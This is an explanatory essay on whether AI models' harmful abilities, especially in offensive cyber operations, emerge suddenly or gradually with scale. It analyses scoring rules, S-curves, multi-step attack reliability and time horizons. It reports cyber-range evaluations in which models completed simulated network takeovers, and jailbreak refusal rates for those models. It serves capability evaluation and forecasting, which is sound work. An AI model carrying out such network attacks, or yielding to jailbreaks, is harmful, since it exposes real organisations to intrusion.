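# Whether a language model's ability to cause harm rises sharply or gradually with scale

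## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers have trained each generation of these models with more text and computing power, and each has done better at most of the tasks people give it. Some of those tasks are harmful. A model that can find faults in a company's software for its engineers can also find them for a thief, so developers and governments test new models on harmful tasks. People disagree about whether the ability to do such tasks rises gradually as models get larger, or stays absent for several generations and then appears suddenly.

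A result from December 2026 shows why this question is hard to settle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models took over its hardest range in every completed run, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

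Perhaps GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the ability and its successors have it. Or perhaps it had most of what the attack needs but kept failing at one or two points, in which case its score of zero would not reflect considerable earlier growth. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a comparison by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, offers some evidence of gradual growth. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on individual network-attack exercises and GPT-6 Astra 100%. The figures were 85% and 100% for finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and 51% and 52% for evading detection. These gaps are small for two models that a harder test separates completely. But the evidence is weak, because Irregular's exercises are not the steps of AISI's attack, and a model can be good at every part of a job and still fail to combine them. Irregular also called the overall change a sharp increase.

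The answer matters most to whoever has to warn about harmful abilities. A better test of the older model could have found the ability if it had been growing gradually, but not if it appeared suddenly in the newer model.

### Scale, loss and success rates

Scale means the compute, parameters and data that developers use to train a model. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and data is counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3, the OpenAI model on which much of the early argument rests, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took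 roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Scale in this sense excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions after training.

Training directly reduces the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token, or piece of text. The penalty is larger when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. Loss falls predictably with scale, and researchers call the formula that describes the fall a scaling law. It is a power law, which means that each doubling of a resource multiplies the loss by the same factor. An early estimate by Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent for parameters at about 0.076, as van Duijn and colleagues recount. Doubling the parameters then multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, provided that data is not the bottleneck. Each doubling therefore cuts the remaining loss by about five percent, and a developer can forecast the next cut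 before paying for it.

To find out whether a model can do a given task, people use a benchmark rather than the model's loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For a single task, the basic quantity is the per-attempt success rate p, the probability that one independent attempt completes the task. On an earlier and easier range, AISI saw Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finish the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so the natural estimate of p is 0.3. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, and zero successes would not show that p is zero, because a model with a true rate of 5% will fail all ten about 60% of the time.

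The last term needed is the logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications rather than the equal additions of an ordinary, linear scale, so 1% is as far from 10% as 10% is from 100%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. On a linear graph, accuracy barely rises between the first two models and then jumps by 72 points. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) uses this linear graph and describes GPT-3's addition as flat up to 13 billion parameters. In multiples, however, accuracy rose eightfold while the model roughly doubled in size, then tenfold while it grew more than thirteenfold, so accuracy grew faster per doubling in model size during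 the stretch described as flat.

### Three meanings of "sharp"

People who call a rise sharp may be talking about the score, scale or calendar time, and a rise can be sharp in one of these and smooth in another.

A benchmark score can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily, if the benchmark records only whether the skill has passed a certain mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, models the skill as z = a log s + b, where s is scale and a and b are constants. Plotted against the logarithm of scale, z is a straight line. The recorded result is 0 while z is below the mark τ and 1 once z is above it, so it jumps at a single point although the skill does not. A score can also jump because the skill did, and most of the difficulty arises because the graph of the score looks the same in both cases. In harmful tasks, the pass mark is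 often part of the task itself rather than an examiner's arbitrary choice, since an attacker either controls the network or does not.

An ability rises sharply with scale if, across a series of similarly trained models of different sizes, results stay flat over a long range of scale and then climb. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected graphs of this kind. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose well above that at 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern on the same problems, but the rise came at 10²³ operations, five times as much compute. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better than chance where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not. So even where an ability rises sharply, it does not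 do so at a fixed model size. Gaps between model sizes also make it hard to tell how sharp a rise is. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so its results cannot show whether an improvement between those sizes was gradual or sudden.

Gradual progress can also look sudden because developers release models one at a time. If an ability doubles every 4.7 months and a developer releases a model every nine and a half months, users see no change between releases and then a fourfold rise in a day. The 4.7-month figure comes from AISI, which tracks time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber ability was doubling every eight months, and by February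 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. It was unclear whether they began a new trend or made a one-time jump, and two results could hardly settle the question.

The December result was a sharp rise in score in a short time. It shows very little about scale, because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are successive products and may differ in much besides the compute used to train them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on defending computer networks, responded to the latest models with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). That alarm is reasonable, and "step change" can be accurate for network defenders even if every measure of capability rises smoothly with compute, because they face whichever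 models exist at the time.

### Ability, willingness and harm

Ability, the subject so far, is what a model can do when nothing holds it back. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure it. Willingness, a separate quantity, is how often a model goes along with a harmful request instead of refusing. The term doesn't imply that the model has wishes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives refusal rates on a set of jailbreak tests, which are requests designed to get round a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of them and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. The ability to attack a network rose between the same two models.

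An ordinary criminal using the public version might therefore get less out of the newer model than out of the older one, or might get more if one request in twelve getting through is enough. We can't determine which from the refusal rates alone, or from the cyber range. They do show that a graph of ability against scale doesn't measure what a model will do for the next person who asks.

Actual harm is even further removed, since it depends on who attacks and how well the target defends itself. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the simulated network had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching, nobody to respond to an intrusion, and no real users. It was also small and ran entirely on its own premises, which AISI calls unusual today. Some of these differences from a real network made the attack easier, but others may have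 made it harder, because the old systems accumulated in a real company give an intruder more to exploit.

In 2026, reports of a rise in attacks came later than the record rate of software fixes. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. He attributed the danger to old weaknesses that people had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find at scale. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that it had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted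 attacks since September.

These statements seem to conflict, but they may be counting different things, since AI-assisted incidents can multiply while exploitation as a whole lags far behind the number of newly found weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the rise to attackers combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access, rather than to a leap in what the best models can do. None of the weaknesses they used was new. Harm can therefore climb steeply while the ability of the best models stays the same, because more people get hold of what already exists. It can also stay flat through a jump in ability if defenders patch fast enough.

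### Where the dispute came from

The argument about sudden abilities began with harmless tasks. In a project called BIG-bench, about 450 researchers assembled 204 tasks for language models. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that performance on most of the tasks improved steadily as models got larger. On others it stayed near zero and then jumped, which the researchers called breakthrough behaviour.

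This pattern is now called emergence, a name Wei and colleagues gave it in 2022. They defined an ability as emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". They took the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay *More Is Different* argued that large systems show properties one would not work out from their parts. Wei and colleagues also claimed that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. This was surprising because loss follows its scaling law across more than seven orders of magnitude.

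The definition depends on what "present" means. In practice, Wei and colleagues counted an ability as absent when a model scored about as well as random guessing, so their definition describes scores and leaves open what happens inside the network. Berti and colleagues, following a proposal by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, hold that an ability is most convincingly emergent when someone can identify a compact mechanism in the network that produces it. By their account, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have never been tested for such a mechanism.

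When a tester reports that a model cannot do something, a larger model with the same basic design may still be able to do it. The 2022 survey gives an example from Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind. PaLM, which kept the same basic design, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

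Wei and colleagues also suggested that risks such as inadvertent deception and the production of harmful content might emerge in the same way. The abilities they listed are things like arithmetic, transliteration and answering exam questions. We would need separate evidence to conclude that the ability to carry out a break-in lasting many hours follows the same pattern.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied that the choice of score had produced the jumps. Wei and colleagues had already raised that possibility and thought it was at best part of the explanation. According to Quanta Magazine, Wei responded that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. This is partly right, and more so when the task is an attack. An intruder who gets nine tenths of the way into a network has not taken control of it, so the all-or-nothing score is the correct one for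 the victim. But a measure of partial progress may be the most useful one available for forecasting what the next model can do.

Both sides agree that large models can do things small ones cannot. They disagree about whether a good enough measurement of the small models would have predicted this. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it usually would. The other side holds that some jumps remain under any reasonable choice of score. On this side, Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), place the turning point at a particular level of loss instead of a particular size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), also on this side, traces sudden gains to a small number of components inside the network.

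## How the same improvement looks on a linear and on a logarithmic scale

Part of the disagreement about whether abilities appear suddenly comes from the axes of the graphs. As an invented example, suppose that a model's odds of completing some harmful task in one attempt start at 1 to 100,000 and rise tenfold with each generation, with no larger jump at any point. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or p/(1 − p), so a model that succeeds half the time has odds of 1.

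| Generation | Odds | p | log₁₀ p | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% | −5.00 | −5 |
| 2 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% | −4.00 | −4 |
| 3 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | −3.00 | −3 |
| 4 | 1 to 100 | 1% | −2.00 | −2 |
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 9% | −1.04 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% | −0.30 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 to 1 | 91% | −0.04 | 1 |
| 8 | 100 to 1 | 99% | −0.004 | 2 |

On a linear graph of p ten centimetres tall, the first four generations are almost at zero, with the fourth just one millimetre up. The fifth is at nine millimetres, which a reader might take for noise. The sixth is at five centimetres and the seventh at just over nine, so these two releases account for about 82 of the 99 percentage points gained.

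On a graph of log p, the first five points lie almost exactly on a straight line, each about one unit above the last. The line bends near 10%, and the remaining steps shrink to 0.74, 0.26 and 0.04, because p cannot exceed 1 and so log p cannot exceed 0. Log-odds have no upper limit, and their graph is straight throughout.

The two logarithmic graphs nearly coincide at the bottom because log-odds equal log p minus log(1 − p). When successes are rare, 1 − p is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to zero, so log-odds and log p are nearly equal. Once failures are rare, log p is close to zero, and log-odds grow further almost entirely because the failure rate keeps falling.

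### From a straight line to an S-curve

The leap on the linear graph follows from the straight line by algebra. Let s be scale, for instance training compute, and suppose that log-odds rise in a straight line with the logarithm of s:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b ln s

Here a sets the starting point and b is the slope. (With natural logarithms, a tenfold gain in odds is a step of 2.3 instead of 1.) Taking the exponential of both sides gives the odds, e^a · s^b, and solving for p gives

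p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b ln s))

This is the logistic function, whose graph against ln s is a symmetrical S. Its slope is b·p·(1 − p), which reaches a maximum of b/4 when p is one half. At a success rate of 0.1%, the slope is about 250 times smaller than that maximum. Plotting p produces a steep middle whenever the odds grow by a steady factor, so the steepness doesn't require a special cause, such as a new mechanism inside the model.

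A logarithmic horizontal axis also affects the shape of the graph. Mind Matters (2023) published a criticism of emergence graphs based on an imagined model whose accuracy rises in direct proportion to its number of parameters. The graph is a straight line when accuracy is plotted against the number of parameters, but it curves sharply upward when the axis is logarithmic. The criticism is fair, but an ordinary test could still miss the ability in a small model. Under the same rule, if a model with 100 billion parameters scored 50%, one with 100 million would score only 0.05%. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition don't fit the proportional rule, since at first they rose much faster than the model's size.

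### How long the steep part lasts

A success rate of 10% means odds of 1/9, and 90% means odds of 9, so going from one to the other takes an 81-fold gain in odds on any task. How sudden the rise looks depends on how fast the odds grow. It takes 1.9 generations if the odds grow tenfold per generation, four if they triple, and nearly eleven if they grow by half. If b is the slope of log odds against log scale, the required increase in scale is 81^(1/b), which is 81-fold for a slope of 1 and threefold for a slope of 4.

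Biochemists use the same slope to describe how cells respond to a chemical signal. *Ultrasensitivity in signaling cascades revisited* (Altszyler, Ventura and colleagues, 2017) explains that a response with a slope of 1 needs an 81-fold stronger signal to go from 10% to 90% of its maximum, and that researchers call a response ultrasensitive if it needs a smaller increase. The slope can vary continuously, so there is no sharp line between a gradual S-curve and a sudden one.

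Elo ratings in chess measure the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale. If we ignore draws, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds. According to the essay *ai can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, chess programs gained about 50 points a year for 40 years, yet a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later. That reversal is an 81-fold change in odds, or about 760 points, but ten years at 50 points a year gives only 500, enough to take the grandmaster from 81% to 19%. The percentages may be rounded, or progress in that decade may have been faster than average. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* supports the second explanation, since it found fairly regular progress from 1984 to 2018 apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of the usual gains. The essay's main point still holds, because on either figure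 a grandmaster went from winning most games to losing most of them within about a decade, mostly through the sort of progress that had been going on since the 1980s.

The same kind of curve can also rise slowly. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge 41 language models' answers to thousands of text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. The researchers fitted a curve in which the log-odds of success rise at a constant rate. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, success rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 70% in the third quarter of 2025. This increased the odds from 1.5 to 2.3. At that pace, an 81-fold gain in the odds would take about twelve years.

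METR, an organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents, fits a curve that may help explain why these tasks were so much more gradual. The curve is also logistic, but it has task length on the horizontal axis. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives the probability of success as p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ is the logistic function, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate, and β is the steepness. The odds of success depend on the ratio of h to t, so if h becomes ten times longer, the odds on a fixed task rise by the same factor as they would fall if the task were ten times longer.

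Mertens and colleagues found a steepness of 0.27 for their office tasks and 1.08 for METR's software and research tasks. When h grows tenfold, the odds on a given task rise by about a third for the office tasks and nearly triple for METR's. They think this is because METR's tasks tend to have one definite right result, such as finding a particular bug, while office work can be good enough in many ways. Subject matter alone can't explain the gap, because computing and mathematical jobs in their survey had a steepness of only 0.29. If they are right, attacks on computer networks probably belong with METR's tasks, since an exploit either works or doesn't.

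### Which graph is right

The right scale depends on what the reader needs to know. Someone who wants to estimate damage needs p itself. If people make a thousand attempts with each generation in the table, the expected number of successes is 0.01 for the first generation, 10 for the fourth, 91 for the fifth and 500 for the sixth. Going from the first generation to the second adds less than a tenth of a success, while going from the fifth to the sixth adds 409. These two steps have the same height on a log-odds graph. The linear graph is more suitable for estimating damage, and the leap it shows is real, because nearly all the extra successes arrive within a few releases.

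A logarithmic graph gives earlier warning than a linear one. On a linear graph, the hundredfold growth from 0.001% to 0.1% is invisible, though it is the best sign of what is coming. If the pattern holds, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time is three generations away from one that succeeds half the time, and a defender who knows this can use that time to repair systems. Small values of p also matter more when an attacker can try many times, as measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

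A graph of log p instead makes gains at high success rates look small. The move from 50% to 91% takes up about a quarter of the height of the move from 0.001% to 0.01%, even though it makes success likely enough for an attacker to plan around. A ninth generation would raise the success rate from 99% to 99.9%, a tenfold drop in failures, but log p would rise by only 0.004, which is too little to see on the graph.

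Engineers count these last improvements in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. VentureBeat quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying "every single nine is the same amount of work". In the tenfold series, each generation past the seventh adds one nine, so these generations are evenly spaced on a log-odds graph.

Whether extra nines of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) matter depends on the task. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on measuring AI, contrasts an autopilot, where only the last fraction of a percent counts, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate at all could be transformative. Harmful tasks can be of either kind. An intruder whom a single mistake would expose needs near-perfect reliability, while one who can quietly try thousands of targets needs only an occasional success.

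The choice of graph can reverse a conclusion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) plots one trend from METR's data in two ways, each time comparing the leading models with hypothetical cheaper ones that improve more slowly. The leaders' advantage keeps growing when it is measured by the length of task a model can complete. On the second graph, which shows the success rate on tasks of fixed length, the advantage grows and then shrinks, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The second graph is more relevant to a government worried about cheap models reaching one particular dangerous ability, while the first is more relevant to concerns about how far the leading developers might eventually go.

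Log-odds also have drawbacks. A model that fails every attempt in a test has estimated log-odds of minus infinity, which can't be plotted. Readers also find logarithms hard. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents the same count of deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, then asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. About 84% of the linear group answered correctly, against 41% of the logarithmic group. With data on an invented disease, the figures were 92% and 10%.

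It is less clear whether the scale changes what people want done. Romano and colleagues found some differences in policy preferences, but *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, a survey of 2,500 Canadians, found no difference in support for confinement. The misunderstanding is still worrying, because Romano and colleagues suspect that a flattening logarithmic curve looks like a plateau, and in the tenfold series log p flattens just as the model becomes reliable. A warning system that showed officials only the logarithmic graph would therefore be a poor one.

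### The straight line is an assumption

Testers have to check the assumption that log-odds grow steadily for each task. Researchers often choose the logistic curve because it is simple. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability. It assumes that scores rise roughly in line with capability unless the benchmark is far too easy or too hard, and uses an S-curve to smooth the two ends. The essay on measuring AI raises the objection that the curve then determines what counts as an equal step in capability, and that other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well.

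The data often fit an S-curve and a straight line about equally well. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both to scores plotted against the logarithm of compute spent on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers, and both described the observed range well. In Mertens and colleagues' survey of office tasks, fitted success rates for nearly all task lengths fell between 44% and 67%, where a logistic curve is almost straight. They warn that a different curve could give quite different forecasts near 0% and 100%, although one alternative they tried gave similar results.

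METR's data have a similar history. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time explained them well. After later analyses fitted a more flexible curve, he concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. A ceiling below 100% would also bend the line. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses an S-curve to describe the best accuracy attainable with a given amount of training compute, and the curve levels off at different heights for different tasks.

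The most important alternative for rare successes is the Gompertz curve, a lopsided S in which the negative logarithm of p, rather than the odds, changes by a constant factor at each step. Fogelson and colleagues derive it for answers in which every token has to be right. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits models' success rates with a closely related formula that adds a constant for errors that more compute would not remove.

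Logistic and Gompertz curves drawn through the fifth and sixth generations of the series, at 9% and 50%, differ only modestly in their predictions for the next two generations. The logistic curve gives 91% and then 99%, and the Gompertz curve gives 82% and 94%. They differ far more for earlier generations. The logistic curve gives 1% for the fourth generation and 0.1% for the third, while the Gompertz curve gives 0.025% and about 3 in 10 trillion. Three thousand attempts with the third generation would very probably have produced at least one success if the logistic curve is right, but no practical number of attempts would have if the Gompertz curve is right.

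## Why all-or-nothing scoring and long chains of steps make gradual gains look sudden

A success rate roughly follows a Gompertz curve when a task has many parts and every part has to go right. For example, when a model adds two four-digit numbers, a scorer who accepts only the exact answer gives no credit for four correct digits out of five. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that scoring rules like this one can make a steadily improving ability seem to appear suddenly.

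### The arithmetic of exact answers

Let q be the probability that a model gets one token right. If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability q^L. For a five-token answer, raising q from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% raises the chance of an exact answer from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. The first 10-point gain in q adds 5 percentage points and the last adds 26. For a 20-token answer, raising q from 50% to 90% takes the success rate from one in a million to 12%, and nearly all of that rise comes between 80% and 90%.

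Improvement looks much smoother when we count the wrong tokens. The average number of errors in five tokens falls from 2.5 to 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the same amount each time. Schaeffer and colleagues used a similar measure called token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one.

Scale enters through the loss. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so q = e^(−loss). As an illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues let the loss fall as a power of the number of parameters N, so that loss = (c/N)^a, where c and a are constants. The chance of an exact answer is then

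p = q^L = e^(−L(c/N)^a)

and so −ln p = L(c/N)^a. Each doubling of N divides −ln p by the same factor, 2^a, which is the defining property of a Gompertz curve.

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, which rose from 1% to 8% and then 80%, fit this pattern quite well. The corresponding values of −ln p are about 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22, which give an exponent a of about 0.8 between the two smaller models and about 0.9 between the two larger ones. A single steady trend therefore roughly describes both the apparently flat stretch and the jump after it.

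Three rounded figures are weak evidence. The exponent also needs explaining, because loss averaged over ordinary text falls with an exponent of only about 0.076. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% exact answers would take more than 10¹⁷ times as many parameters. Errors in addition must have fallen far faster than errors in general, so forecasting GPT-3's arithmetic would have required measuring errors on addition itself, not just average loss.

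### Tests on arithmetic, benchmarks and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models they could query, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Accuracy seemed to jump with size when they required exact answers of four or five digits, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance.

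They also made the tests larger, because a test of 100 questions can't measure a success rate much below 1%. With more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula q^L predicts.

Many of the reported jumps came from multiple-choice questions, which involve no chain of tokens. The usual scoring counts an answer as right only if the model gave the right option the highest probability. With two options, a rise in that probability from 49% to 51% turns a wrong answer into a right one. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the right one, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps under multiple-choice scoring, the jumps disappeared.

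They then counted the scoring rules under which people had found jumps. The jumps that Jason Wei had listed by hand occurred under only 4 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scoring rules, and more than 92% occurred under exact match or multiple choice. This is suggestive, but those are two of the most common ways to score any benchmark, so part of the concentration may only reflect how often people use them. The LaMDA test is better evidence because it changes only the scoring rule.

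Luck may also have produced some of the jumps. BIG-bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 families of models. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million), and a few would probably show a jump by chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that averaging easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold.

The last experiments used image models, where Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They created some by changing the score:

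- They trained small networks of different sizes to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy on single images rose along an ordinary S-curve, but it seemed to jump when a network had to get all of 6, 8 or 10 images right.
- Transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to classify handwritten characters from many alphabets. Accuracy on single characters rose with size, and requiring three correct in a row produced an apparent jump.
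- Other networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Counting only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, such as 0.003, made the ability seem to appear suddenly.

These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but they can't establish how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. The preprint of Schaeffer and colleagues' *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* called metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", while the conference version called it possibly responsible for some of them. The weaker claim has held up better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps, though others persist under continuous scores.

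### From tokens to steps

The same formula applies to any task whose steps must all succeed. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as one of AISI's cyber ranges does, and that every step is equally reliable and the first failure ends the attempt.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed before a failure or the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
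| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 31.5 |

As per-step reliability rises from 80% to 90%, the average number of steps completed more than doubles. A tester who records only full completions could easily miss this improvement, because ten attempts at a 3.4% success rate will usually all fail. After reliability rises a few more points, the model goes from rarely succeeding to completing most attempts.

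The failure rate per step has to fall from about 6.9% to 0.33%, a 21-fold cut, for the chance of full completion to rise from 10% to 90%. This takes a little over four generations of models if the rate halves with each generation, and between one and two if it falls tenfold.

A longer chain mostly delays the rise. With 320 steps, the per-step failure rate has to fall 22-fold, from 0.72% to 0.033%, which is hardly more than for the shorter chain. But the rise doesn't begin until the failure rate is about a tenth of what the shorter chain required. On a linear axis of per-step reliability, the rise for 320 steps looks extremely steep because it happens within 0.7 percentage points. Chain length therefore explains why an ability can stay invisible for so long better than it explains how many generations the visible rise will take.

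### A half-life for AI agents

Most tasks don't come with a count of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) instead measured a task's length by how long it takes a human. He proposed that an AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own with tools, has a constant chance of failing for each minute of that time.

Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays. If T is the half-life and t is the length of the task, then

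p = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. This holds whether one divides an hour's work into six ten-minute steps or sixty one-minute steps.

The half-life is METR's 50% time horizon, and it determines the horizon at every other reliability level. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing each task will complete three in a row about half the time. METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The predicted 90% horizon is about a seventh of the half-life, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of one hour would therefore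 be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 52 seconds.

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the horizon tenfold. When Ord wrote, METR estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, so each extra nine would have taken about two more years to reach. If horizons doubled every four months, it would take about 13 months.

Ord noticed that as tasks got longer, people's success rates fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and more than a fifth of those that take 12 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would complete 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% because of an arithmetic error, so the gap is wider than he reported.) He suggested that people may be better than agents at fixing earlier mistakes, or that the data may mix people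 of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate either. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, k:

p = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

This is Ord's original model when k equals 1, and when k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. As AI models improved, k changed little, and the gains came almost entirely from a lower failure rate throughout the task.

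This revision predicts more success on long tasks and less on short ones. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with k = 0.6 succeeds about 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% under a constant failure rate. But for an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon, the 99% horizon falls from 52 seconds to about 3 seconds. Ord noted that METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, or slightly better, and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. These data don't yet show how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability.

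The failure rate can fall across many tasks even if an agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it proceeds through any one of them. Ord had already pointed out in the 2025 paper that mixing easy and hard tasks would have the same effect. If an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the rest, it will complete 45% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks, even though its failure rate on each task is constant. With a single constant failure rate across all tasks, an agent that completed 45% of one-hour tasks would complete only 4% of four-hour tasks.

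### METR's time horizon and how fast it is growing

To fit its logistic curve, METR has skilled professionals do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then makes several attempts at each task. In terms of the 50% horizon h and the steepness β, METR gives the horizon at any success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

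At 80%, the bracket equals a quarter, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in early 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies that β was only about 0.6.

The steepness determines how sudden progress on a task will look. If horizons double every four months, success on a task of fixed length takes about 25 months to rise from 10% to 90% when β is 1. Ord's constant failure rate gives 18 months and Hamilton's curve gives 30. With the shallow curve for Opus 4.6, the rise would take about three and a half years. All of these rises are gradual over time, but someone who looked only at every third or fourth release could still see a model that fails the task followed by one that does it fairly reliably.

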